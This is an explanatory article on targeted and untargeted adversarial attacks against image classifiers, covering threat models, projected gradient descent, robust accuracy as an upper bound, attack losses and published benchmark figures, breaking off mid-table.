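# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks in robustness benchmarks

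## Adversarial examples and what a robustness benchmark reports

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. For example, an attacker can alter the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people still see the same panda, but the classifier names another animal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the specific wrong class that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. Robustness benchmarks run a fixed attack against many models on the same test images and report the share of images that each model still classifies correctly.

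### From pixels to a predicted class

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The classifier uses these numbers to compute one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

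Suppose a toy model with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and 0.5 for ship. Softmax turns these into about 57%, 42% and 1.5%, so the model predicts "cat". An attacker who wants any error has to close the gap of 0.3 between cat and dog, whereas one who wants "ship" has to close a gap of 3.6.

Four public datasets recur throughout this literature. *The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) provides images of handwritten digits. Krizhevsky and two colleagues collected CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 also includes many other subjects. ImageNet, in the version described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), contains ordinary photographs from the web.

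| Dataset | Classes | Wrong classes per image | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 9 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 99 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 999 | 50,000 |

Researchers test ImageNet models on the 50,000 validation images, or a sample of them, because the organisers of the ImageNet challenge withhold the labels of its 100,000 test images. ImageNet's classes are also much more alike than CIFAR-10's. It has 120 classes for dogs, one per breed, while CIFAR-10 has only one, so a model that makes an error on ImageNet may only have mistaken one breed of terrier for another.

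### Small changes, and how small

Szegedy and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that an imperceptible change to a test image could alter a network's prediction, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. Most later papers use the term only when the model classified the original image correctly, but some use it for any change of prediction.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to the large number of inputs. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If every input with a positive weight rises by a small amount ε and every input with a negative weight falls by ε, the output grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The change in output therefore grows with n, even though no input moves by more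 than ε. In the toy example, if the dog logit minus the cat logit were a linear function of 3,072 colour values, with weights of average size 0.01, shifting each value by 0.031 would move the difference by about 0.96. That is three times what the attacker needs. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

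The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to an input that a test allows under a stated measure of size. For images, the usual measure is the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale that range to 0–1. A budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets an attack change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to 8 of the original levels. For example, a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

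*RobustBench*, a public ranking of classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. It also ranks classifiers under the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between two images, with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, each budget allows changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, well over the 0.5 limit. The ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to change a single value by 127/255, well over the 8/255 limit.

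Researchers try to set budgets low enough that the right answer stays the same. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that an ℓ∞ budget must stay below 0.5, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into a flat grey square and no classifier can do better than guess. MNIST evaluations often allow 0.3, or about 76 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. A change that large would ruin many photographs, but people can often still read an MNIST digit because its pixels are nearly all pure black or pure white.

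### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

The budget is part of a threat model, a description of the kind of attacker a test assumes. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong output will do, or targeted, where the attacker needs a particular wrong output. A vandal who puts stickers on a stop sign is content with any misreading. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an experiment in which black and white stickers defeated a road-sign classifier. A malware author's attack is targeted. If a scanner sorts files into "benign" and a dozen families of malware, it still blocks a file labeled with the wrong family, so the author needs the label "benign".

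A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, and can compute how each input value affects each logit. A black-box attacker sees either nothing or only the model's outputs, which may include scores for the classes or only the final label. NIST also lists gray-box attacks, in which the attacker might know the model's design but not its parameters.

RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, which may seem too pessimistic for a model available only through a company's interface. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A second reason is that a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but the reverse does not hold.

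Most benchmarks define the attacker's capability mainly by the budget, which is the least realistic part of the threat model. An attacker using stickers, for example, isn't limited to changes of 8 brightness levels. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model "highly limited", but they keep it because it gives robustness an exact definition and because a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

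### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Within a budget, an attacker still has to find a change that works. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to train networks and to test them. It needs a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. With x for the altered image, y for the correct class, α for the step size and Π for the return to the allowed region, one update is

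xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ).

Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. With those settings, the search runs as follows for a red value that was originally 120.

1. Start at a random point within the budget. The red value begins at, say, 125.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It has one entry per colour value, and the sign of the entry shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. Move every value by α in the direction that increases it. After two steps upwards the red value stands at 129.
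3. Project: move any value that has left the allowed range back to its nearest edge. The limit here is 128, so 129 becomes 128.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until the model gives a wrong class or the steps run out. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest CIFAR-10 test.
5. If the model still gives the right class, restart from a new random point. The attack succeeds on an image if any of the runs does.

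A targeted attack follows the same procedure but uses a loss defined by the target class. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced earlier, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

Restarts help because the loss has many separate peaks within the perturbation budget, and each run climbs only one of them. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The peaks were far apart but had very similar heights, so they conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones. This describes typical runs, however, and if the model only barely classifies an image correctly under attack, a slightly higher peak can be enough to cause a misclassification.

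The number of steps an attack needs depends on the model. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one evaluation needed a million. They advise evaluators to double the number of steps and check that the attack does not succeed more often. They also cite earlier work that found at least ten random starts effective.

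### Why the reported figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Leaving the input unchanged is also allowed, so an input that the model misclassifies without any alteration counts as an error. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Exact robust accuracy is hard to compute because it depends on how the network classifies every allowed version of each image. With 17 permitted levels for each of 3,072 values, a single CIFAR image has roughly 10^3,780 allowed versions, too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that the computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently in all cases.

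Benchmarks run an attack on each image and count the images the model still classifies correctly. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can confirm the error by running the model on the example. If the attack finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed one. Accuracy under attack is therefore equal to or higher than true robust accuracy.

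Mądry and colleagues' results for one MNIST network, at ε = 0.3, show how much the search matters:

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, single run | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, single run | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, and its measured accuracy kept falling after its makers' own tests. In the *MNIST Challenge*, a public contest to break an MNIST model, the strongest initial entry, PGD with 50 restarts, left accuracy at 89.62% in November 2017. By May 2018, an outside entrant had reduced it to 88.85%.

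Exact verifiers can check what PGD misses on small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier that searches exhaustively and returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. For two of the networks tested, it returned one or the other for every test image at every budget tried. PGD had missed some adversarial examples, and it missed more at larger budgets. Such exact methods do not scale to large models. Faster methods can prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues find that this bound is often far too low, so RobustBench publishes only upper bounds.

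An upper bound on robust accuracy can also be very loose. Some defences cause gradient masking, where the model's gradients don't guide an attack towards adversarial examples. PGD then fails to find examples that exist. One warning sign is a black-box attack that succeeds more often than the white-box ones, as happened with a model on RobustBench. The model's accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that the benchmark runs. It fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues reran only the black-box attack with 30 restarts.

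The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy appears smaller on most current models, but it varies. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers under both attacks, using the same 1,000 images and a perturbation size of 4/255. Moving from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack lowers accuracy from 46.5% to 42.2% for a ResNet-101 and from 63.9% to 62.3% for a Swin-L, a newer and larger model. Because these drops differ (4.3 and 1.6 points), no fixed correction would convert a PGD figure into an AutoAttack figure.

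A robustness benchmark typically reports a model's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy. For the leading CIFAR-10 entry at 8/255, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 RobustBench models, reports a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack. Of the 10,000 test images, the model misclassified about 640 before any attack. AutoAttack found adversarial examples for about 1,830 more and none for the remaining 7,528. The robust accuracy does not show which wrong classes the model assigned to those 1,830 images.

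## What each kind of attack measures

An untargeted attack can succeed on an image if an allowed perturbation can make the model predict any wrong class, while a targeted attack can succeed only if one can make the model predict the chosen wrong class. The two kinds of attack can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Reachable classes

Take a model f, an image x with correct class y, and the set B(x) of all versions of x that the perturbation budget allows. A wrong class j is reachable from x if the model assigns at least one of those versions to j. The reachable classes form the set

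R(x) = { j ≠ y : f(x′) = j for some x′ in B(x) }.

An untargeted attack can succeed on x exactly when R(x) is not empty, and an attack with target class t can succeed exactly when R(x) contains t. In the toy example, the logit for dog is 0.3 below the logit for cat, and the logit for ship is 3.6 below it. If the budget lets an attacker shift the difference between any two logits by at most 1, dog is reachable but ship is not, so an untargeted attack or one aimed at "dog" can succeed, while one aimed at "ship" will always fail.

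A larger budget can only add classes to R(x). When the budget is tiny, R(x) is empty for almost every image that the model classifies correctly. A huge budget puts nearly every wrong class in R(x), because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. Targeted and untargeted attacks therefore differ mainly at intermediate budgets, where R(x) contains some of the wrong classes but not all.

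*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) defines the targeted risk for each ordered pair of classes (i, j) as the probability that an image of class i has an allowed version that the model assigns to class j. Averaging this risk over the classes i shows how exposed class j is as a target, and averaging over all pairs gives a single targeted risk for the model. Sometimes only one pair matters, as in Carlini and colleagues' example of malicious programs that pass as benign.

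If a model misclassifies an image before any attack, an attack can reach that wrong class without changing the image. Papers differ on whether to count such images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave them out of their untargeted success rate, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times (1 − untargeted success rate). For the leading CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey, AutoAttack's untargeted success rate is 19.6% over the images the model classified correctly before the attack, and 24.7% over all images.

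### How the rates limit one another

Suppose there are K classes and the attacks are perfect, meaning that they find a suitable change whenever one exists. Let U be the untargeted success rate over all images, including those that the model misclassifies from the start, so that robust accuracy is 1 − U. Let T be the targeted success rate averaged over every image and every wrong class. Then

T ≤ U ≤ (K − 1)T.

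The proof takes one image at a time. Write rᵢ for the number of classes reachable from image i, which lies between 0 and K − 1. The untargeted attack scores uᵢ = 1 if rᵢ is at least 1, and uᵢ = 0 otherwise. A targeted attack on each of the K − 1 wrong classes in turn succeeds in a share rᵢ/(K − 1) of its attempts. If rᵢ = 0, both scores are 0. If rᵢ is at least 1, then rᵢ/(K − 1) ≤ 1 ≤ rᵢ. So in every case

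rᵢ/(K − 1) ≤ uᵢ ≤ rᵢ.

Averaging over the images turns the left side into T, the middle into U and the right side into (K − 1)T.

The untargeted success rate U equals the targeted rate T when every vulnerable image can be pushed into any wrong class, and equals (K − 1)T when each has exactly one reachable class. A targeted rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 is therefore compatible with an untargeted rate anywhere from 10% to 90%, and a targeted rate of 0.1% on ImageNet is compatible with anything from 0.1% to 99.9%. The average number of reachable classes per vulnerable image is (K − 1)T/U, so calculating it requires both rates.

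Many papers report a third number, accuracy under targeted attack, which is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack has aimed at a target. It obeys

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under targeted attack ≤ 1 − targeted success rate.

An image with no reachable wrong class stays correct under any attack within the budget, so every image that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards accuracy under targeted attack. This proves the left half of the inequality. The right half holds because an image that has reached its target class is wrong, so no image is both correct and a targeted success, and the two shares add up to at most 1. If they add up to less, the remaining images ended in a wrong class other than the target.

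*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) gives figures for all three quantities on one ImageNet model, at a budget of 16/255. Accuracy was 0.1% under an untargeted attack and 0.6% under an attack with random targets. The targeted attack reached its target on 98.6% of images and missed it on 1.4%, so the chain is 0.1% ≤ 0.6% ≤ 1.4%. The gap between the last two figures means that the model put 0.8% of images in a wrong class other than the target. The model was so weak at this large budget that the choice of goal hardly affected the results.

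### Imperfect attacks, and the case of two classes

Real attacks miss some adversarial examples, so measured rates can violate inequalities that hold for perfect attacks. T can exceed U if the targeted runs find errors that the untargeted run missed, and U can exceed (K − 1)T if the targeted runs search poorly. A model's measured accuracy can also be lower under a targeted attack than under an untargeted one, although its true robust accuracy is never higher than either. Only the right half of the accuracy chain always holds for measured rates, because it depends only on how the model classified the attacked images.

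*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a case on ImageNet where a targeted attack caused more errors than an untargeted one because it searched more thoroughly. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one untargeted step, produced an error rate of about 63–69% at budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. An attack that took many small steps towards a single chosen class produced an error rate above 99%. That rate counts every misclassified image, whether or not it reached the chosen class, so it is 1 − accuracy under targeted attack, not a targeted success rate.

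Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both kinds of search for this reason. Some evaluators go further and use multi-targeted search, which runs one targeted search for each of several wrong classes. Its goal is still untargeted because it counts any error as a success.

When there are only two classes, the two goals coincide. If a scanner's only labels are "malicious" and "benign", the only way to misclassify a malicious file is to call it benign. Since K − 1 is 1, the inequality becomes T ≤ U ≤ T, so robust accuracy equals 1 − T. Even an imperfect attack will usually give the same result for both goals, because raising the probability of the wrong class is the same as lowering the probability of the correct one. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it takes the same steps in both cases.

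### Ten images, two models, two rankings

In this example, a classification problem has four classes, so each image has three wrong classes, and the test set has ten images. Models A and B classify all ten correctly before any attack. The attacks are perfect.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Images with no reachable class | 3 | 5 |
| Images with one reachable class | 4 | 0 |
| Images with two reachable classes | 2 | 0 |
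| Images with three reachable classes | 1 | 5 |
| Robust accuracy | 30% | 50% |
| Untargeted success rate (U) | 70% | 50% |
| Average targeted success rate (T) | 36.7% | 50% |

An untargeted attack succeeds on seven of model A's images and five of model B's, so B looks more robust. The targeted rate counts successes over 30 combinations of image and target. The attacker succeeds in 4·1 + 2·2 + 1·3 = 11 of them on model A and 5·3 = 15 on model B, so A looks more robust by this measure. The two measures disagree because the attacker can cause errors on more of model A's images, but usually only toward one wrong class, while each of model B's images either resists every target or can be misclassified as any of them.

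Each ranking is correct for a different kind of attacker. The vandal with stickers succeeds more often against A. An attacker who needs one particular label, and is equally likely to need any of the three, succeeds more often against B. Real models also have conflicting scores, as a later section shows for ImageNet.

Accuracy under targeted attack is less well defined than either rate, because R(x) doesn't determine it. When a perfect attack can't reach its target, it may return the original image, which the model classifies correctly, or its last attempt, which the model may put in another wrong class. For model A, ten of the 30 combinations pair an unreachable target with an image that has some other reachable class. A's accuracy under targeted attack can range from 30% to 63.3%, depending on what the attack returns in those ten, while B's is always 50%. Which model ranks higher on this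 measure can therefore depend on what the attack is programmed to return when it fails.

Evaluators often draw one random target per image instead of trying every target. The expected result is still T, but in a small sample the actual result can vary widely with the draw. On model A the number of hits could range from one to seven, and in about 23% of draws it would be at least five, the number on model B. With 10,000 images this noise shrinks to half a percentage point or less.

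### The easiest, the average and the hardest target

The result of a targeted attack depends on how the target class is chosen. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used three rules. In the average case, they drew the target at random from the wrong classes. In the best case for the attacker, they attacked every wrong class and reported the one that needed the smallest change. In the worst case, they reported the one that needed the largest change.

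The best case is in effect an untargeted attack, carried out by attacking every target and keeping the closest result. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate way of doing this. At a fixed budget, the best case succeeds on an image if the attack can reach at least one target class, and the worst case succeeds only if it can reach all of them. In the ten-image example, the best-case success rates are 70% for A and 50% for B, and the worst-case rates are 10% for A and 50% for B.

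Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest change that reached the target instead of fixing a budget, so they could report the average size of that change. The table shows their ℓ2 results for three undefended networks, on which the attack reached its target every time.

| Mean ℓ2 change | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
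| ImageNet | 0.32 (untargeted) | 0.96 | 2.22 (least-likely) |

On CIFAR-10, reaching a random target class took about twice as large a change to the image as reaching the easiest one, and on ImageNet three times as large. The mean for the easiest target on CIFAR-10 is probably a little too low as a measure of effort, because the network misclassified about 20% of the images from the start and those needed no change. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tested only images that the network had classified correctly.

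Even the hardest CIFAR-10 targets needed a mean change of only 0.51, close to RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On an undefended network, targeted and untargeted attacks therefore differ in the size of the change they need, but their success rates at a standard budget can be almost the same.

A weak search makes the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks look larger than it is. Carlini and Wagner also ran the fast gradient sign method on the same CIFAR-10 network, with whatever step size worked. It succeeded for 99% of images in the best case, 51% in the average case and 1% in the worst case. Their own attack succeeded for 100% in all three, so the wrong classes were reachable, and the 49% and 99% failure rates in the average and worst cases were due to the weaker search.

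Distance-based scores that do not rely on an attack can also be targeted or untargeted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduces one such score, CLEVER, and reports its untargeted and targeted averages separately, comparing each with the size of the changes that attacks of the same kind found.

### Least-likely targets

Trying every target takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner approximated some of their ImageNet results with 100 random targets per image. Choosing the class the model scores lowest on the clean image, known as the least-likely target, gives a hard target with less computation.

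*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) targeted the least-likely class to produce "more interesting mistakes". The untargeted methods of the time only pushed the model away from the correct class, which the paper considers sufficient for MNIST and CIFAR-10 because their few classes are very different from one another. For a well-trained classifier, the least-likely class is usually very unlike the true one, so a successful attack might make the model classify a dog as an aeroplane. But the class with the lowest score on the clean image isn't necessarily the furthest away once the attacker starts to change pixels, so it may not be Carlini and Wagner's worst case.

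For a defended model, the choice of target can change the reported accuracy by 20 points. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on images altered by a single gradient step, a cheap form of the training that Mądry and colleagues had used. Its clean accuracy was about 80%. They then attacked it with PGD in three ways:

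| Attack | Accuracy after 10 steps | Accuracy after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, least-likely target | 73.08% | 73.05% |
| PGD, random target | 70.24% | 70.11% |
| PGD, untargeted | 53.98% | 53.02% |

These results are old, and the best current models do much better, but the untargeted attack was clearly more effective. It lowered the model's accuracy by about 27 points, compared with roughly 7 for the attack aimed at the least-likely class. Doubling the number of steps barely changed the targeted results, so running the same search for longer would probably not have closed the gap.

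The targeted rows give accuracy under targeted attack, not how often the attack reached its target. The 70.11% accuracy under random targets means the attack reached its target on at most 29.89% of images. The real rate could be far lower, because that 29.89% includes images that ended in some other wrong class and many of the one in five that the network got wrong before the attack. The untargeted row is not the model's true robust accuracy either, since Li and Yu report 44.3% for their method under AutoAttack. Changing the goal from random targets to any error lowered accuracy by 17 points here, and changing to a stronger untargeted search lowered it by about 9 more.

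### How much further away is a chosen class?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether the extra distortion needed to choose the target shrinks as images get larger. They scaled the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained separate models at each size. The three datasets were vegetable seeds (15 classes), food (30 classes) and images from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. For each size they took the most robust model and found the mean squared error, the average squared change per colour value, at which 90% of attacks succeeded. The table shows the targeted figure divided by the untargeted one.

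| Dataset and target | 64 px | 128 px | 256 px | 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Seeds, hardest class | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food, average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food, hardest class | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| Generators, average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| Generators, hardest class | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the increase in perturbation size for targeted attacks as limited. In squared error, the increase is a factor of about 2 to 4 on average and 3 to 6.5 for the hardest class. In straight-line distance, the usual measure for perturbation budgets, the factors are about 1.5 to 2 and 1.7 to 2.5. The researchers found no pair of source and target classes for which an attack was practically infeasible. This agrees with Carlini and Wagner's 100% success rates, though neither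 experiment capped the size of the perturbation in advance.

The evidence that the gap narrows is more mixed. The ratio falls fairly steadily for food, falls and then levels off for seeds, and ends higher than it began for the generators. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect numerical noise at very small perturbations. A change of model could also explain the rise for the generators, because the most robust generator model at 400 pixels has a different design from those at smaller sizes and shrinks its input to 224 pixels before classifying it.

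They also prove a theorem that predicts the gap will vanish as the number of pixels grows. It uses a geometric fact about high-dimensional spaces: if a region fills at least half of a cube of possible images, nearly all of the cube lies close to it. A single target class may fill much less than half, so an attacker may first have to cover extra distance. The proof bounds that extra distance by √(ln(1/V)/π), where V is the smallest share of the cube that any class fills. For V = 1% this is about 1.2, whatever the number of pixels. For a fixed mean squared error, the distance an attacker may travel grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so the extra 1.2 becomes a smaller fraction of it.

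The theorem assumes that the images of a class are spread fairly evenly through the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this and found that each class of real images instead sits in a region that shrinks very quickly as resolution rises. Under those conditions, this kind of bound on the chance of a successful attack falls below zero and is uninformative. The evidence for a small and narrowing gap therefore comes from the measurements, which support the claim that the gap is small better than the claim that it is narrowing.

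### Which kind is "stronger"?

Published papers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are stronger. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) concludes that targeted attacks are much weaker, and cites *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) for the same view.

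Most of the conflict disappears once "stronger" is applied separately to attacks and to defences, as Engstrom and colleagues do. An attack that can produce any chosen wrong class is stronger than one that can only cause some error, because producing a chosen wrong class is already an error. A defence that resists only targeted attacks is weaker than one that resists untargeted attacks. The order reverses because a defender claims that an attack will fail. If an attack can produce no wrong class, it cannot produce a chosen one, but a model can block one chosen class and still fail on all the others.

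High accuracy under targeted attack is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker aims for one chosen wrong class and ignores the other possible errors. The robustness claims for adversarial logit pairing, the method used to train the ImageNet model that Engstrom and colleagues broke, covered only targeted attacks.

Lindqvist also uses experiments to argue that targeted attacks barely hurt even undefended models, a claim that the definitions alone can't settle. The tested model classified 84.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The table gives its accuracy under several attacks with random targets and under their untargeted versions. "CW" is Carlini and Wagner's attack, and κ sets how confidently the model must misclassify the altered image.

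| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CW, ℓ2, κ = 0 | 84.0% | 8.5% |
| CW, ℓ2, κ = 40 | 85.7% | 7.9% |
| CW, ℓ∞, κ = 0 | 72.7% | 23.6% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 44.9% | 10.9% |

An accuracy of 84.0% means that the ℓ2 attack reached its target on at most 16% of images. Carlini and Wagner used the same attack on their own CIFAR-10 network and reached random targets on 100% of images, with a mean change of 0.33. The two networks differ in design, but both are ordinary undefended networks with a clean accuracy of 80–84%, so architecture alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

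A fault in the run is more likely. The ℓ2 attack has no budget, and Carlini and colleagues advise that an attack without a budget should eventually succeed on every image, even if it has to turn the image into a real example of another class. If it doesn't, it has been applied incorrectly. A search that returned the original image after each failure would leave accuracy almost unchanged, as happened here. With κ = 40, accuracy rose above its clean value, so the attack corrected some of the model's mistakes.

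Lindqvist ran the two ℓ2 attacks with one software library and the other attacks with another. Every targeted attack from the second library did serious damage, including the PGD attack, which cut accuracy to 44.9%. The results support only the narrower claim that each untargeted attack lowered accuracy further than its targeted counterpart. The inequality between robust accuracy and accuracy under targeted attack already predicts this for perfect attacks, and the difference gives no reason to think an undefended model is safe from an attacker with a target.

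### Proving robustness means ruling out every target

The same logic governs proofs of robustness. To prove that no untargeted attack can succeed on an image, a defender has to show that the correct class keeps the highest logit against every rival, for every allowed change. Writing z for the logits, the condition is

z_y(x′) − z_t(x′) > 0 for every x′ in B(x) and every wrong class t.

With K classes, a claim of untargeted robustness is a conjunction of K − 1 targeted claims, one for each wrong class. That makes nine for a CIFAR-10 image and 999 for an ImageNet image. A verifier may check them separately or together, but the whole claim fails if any one of them does. The largest budget at which an image is safe from untargeted attack is therefore the smallest of its K − 1 targeted limits. An attacker can refute the claim with a single adversarial example, in whichever class is easiest to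 reach.

A proof that rules out only some of the wrong classes still limits a targeted attacker. If a verifier rules out seven of the nine wrong classes for a CIFAR-10 image, an attack with a random target can succeed with a probability of at most 2/9, although an untargeted attack may still always succeed. A proof about one target can also be all that a defender needs. The operator of a malware scanner with a dozen malware families might be satisfied with a proof that no allowed change makes the scanner label a malicious file "benign", even if an attacker may still be able to make it mistake one family for another.

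Carlini and colleagues note that the guarantee from either kind of proof usually covers only a specific set of inputs, such as the images in a test set.

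## How the search is steered, and when several targeted runs beat one untargeted run

An attacker who wants any error can run a separate targeted search for each wrong class. Ordinary PGD instead runs one untargeted search, following the gradient of a single loss that covers all the wrong classes. On many models, the separate searches find errors that the single search misses, because an untargeted loss can steer the search towards a class it can't reach.

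### Three losses

Attackers most often run PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct class y:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Developers usually train classifiers to make this loss small, and the attacker pushes it the other way. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, write its gradient as a weighted sum over the wrong classes i:

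∇CE = Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_y), summed over all i ≠ y.

Each wrong class counts in proportion to its current probability, so the search mostly follows the classes that the model already finds plausible.

The margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the correct logit:

M = max z_i − z_y, with the maximum taken over all i ≠ y.

The margin loss is positive when the model predicts a wrong class and negative when it predicts the right one. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, count this direct link to the model's decision as an advantage over cross-entropy. At each step, the gradient of the margin loss involves only the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, which can change during the run.

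The targeted logit difference, z_t − z_y, compares the true class y with a class t chosen in advance. If the difference rises above zero, the model no longer predicts y, but it may not predict t either. Suppose an attack on the toy cat photograph aims at "ship" and ends with logits of 2.0 for cat, 2.1 for ship and 2.5 for dog. The model predicts "dog", so the attack succeeds by the untargeted criterion but fails by the targeted one. An attacker who needs "ship" has to raise its logit above all the others, which means maximising z_t − max z_i over all i ≠ t, or minimising the cross-entropy loss for t.

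Before the attack, the toy model's logits were 4.1 for cat, 3.8 for dog and 0.5 for ship. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each logit up or down at that point.

| What the attack climbs | Cat (correct) | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, away from cat | −0.43 | +0.42 | +0.02 |
| Margin loss | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Logit difference, target ship | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Cross-entropy, towards ship | −0.57 | −0.42 | +0.98 |

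Cross-entropy and the margin loss have gradients in almost the same direction here, because dog has nearly all of the probability not assigned to cat. The cross-entropy gradient is less than half as large, but this makes no difference to a version of PGD that uses only the gradient's sign. The logit difference for ship doesn't depend on the dog logit. Cross-entropy towards ship lowers the dog logit, so it moves the image away from the easiest error while moving it towards the chosen one.

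### Lowering the correct class is not the same as raising another

In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare the direction that lowers the correct class's probability with the direction that raises the probability of the strongest wrong class. They prove that, with more than two classes, the cosine of the angle between these directions lies strictly between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical). In the toy example, their formula gives a cosine of more than 0.99 between lowering cat and raising dog, and 0.12 between lowering cat and raising ship.

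A high cross-entropy loss therefore doesn't guarantee an error. With K classes, the model must be right if it gives the correct class a probability above 1/2, and it must be wrong if that probability is below 1/K. In between, whether it is right depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes. This range runs from 10% to 50% for CIFAR-10 and from 0.1% to 50% for ImageNet.

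Liu and colleagues found the following pair of altered versions of one image, both within a budget of 8/255, on a classifier with ten classes:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
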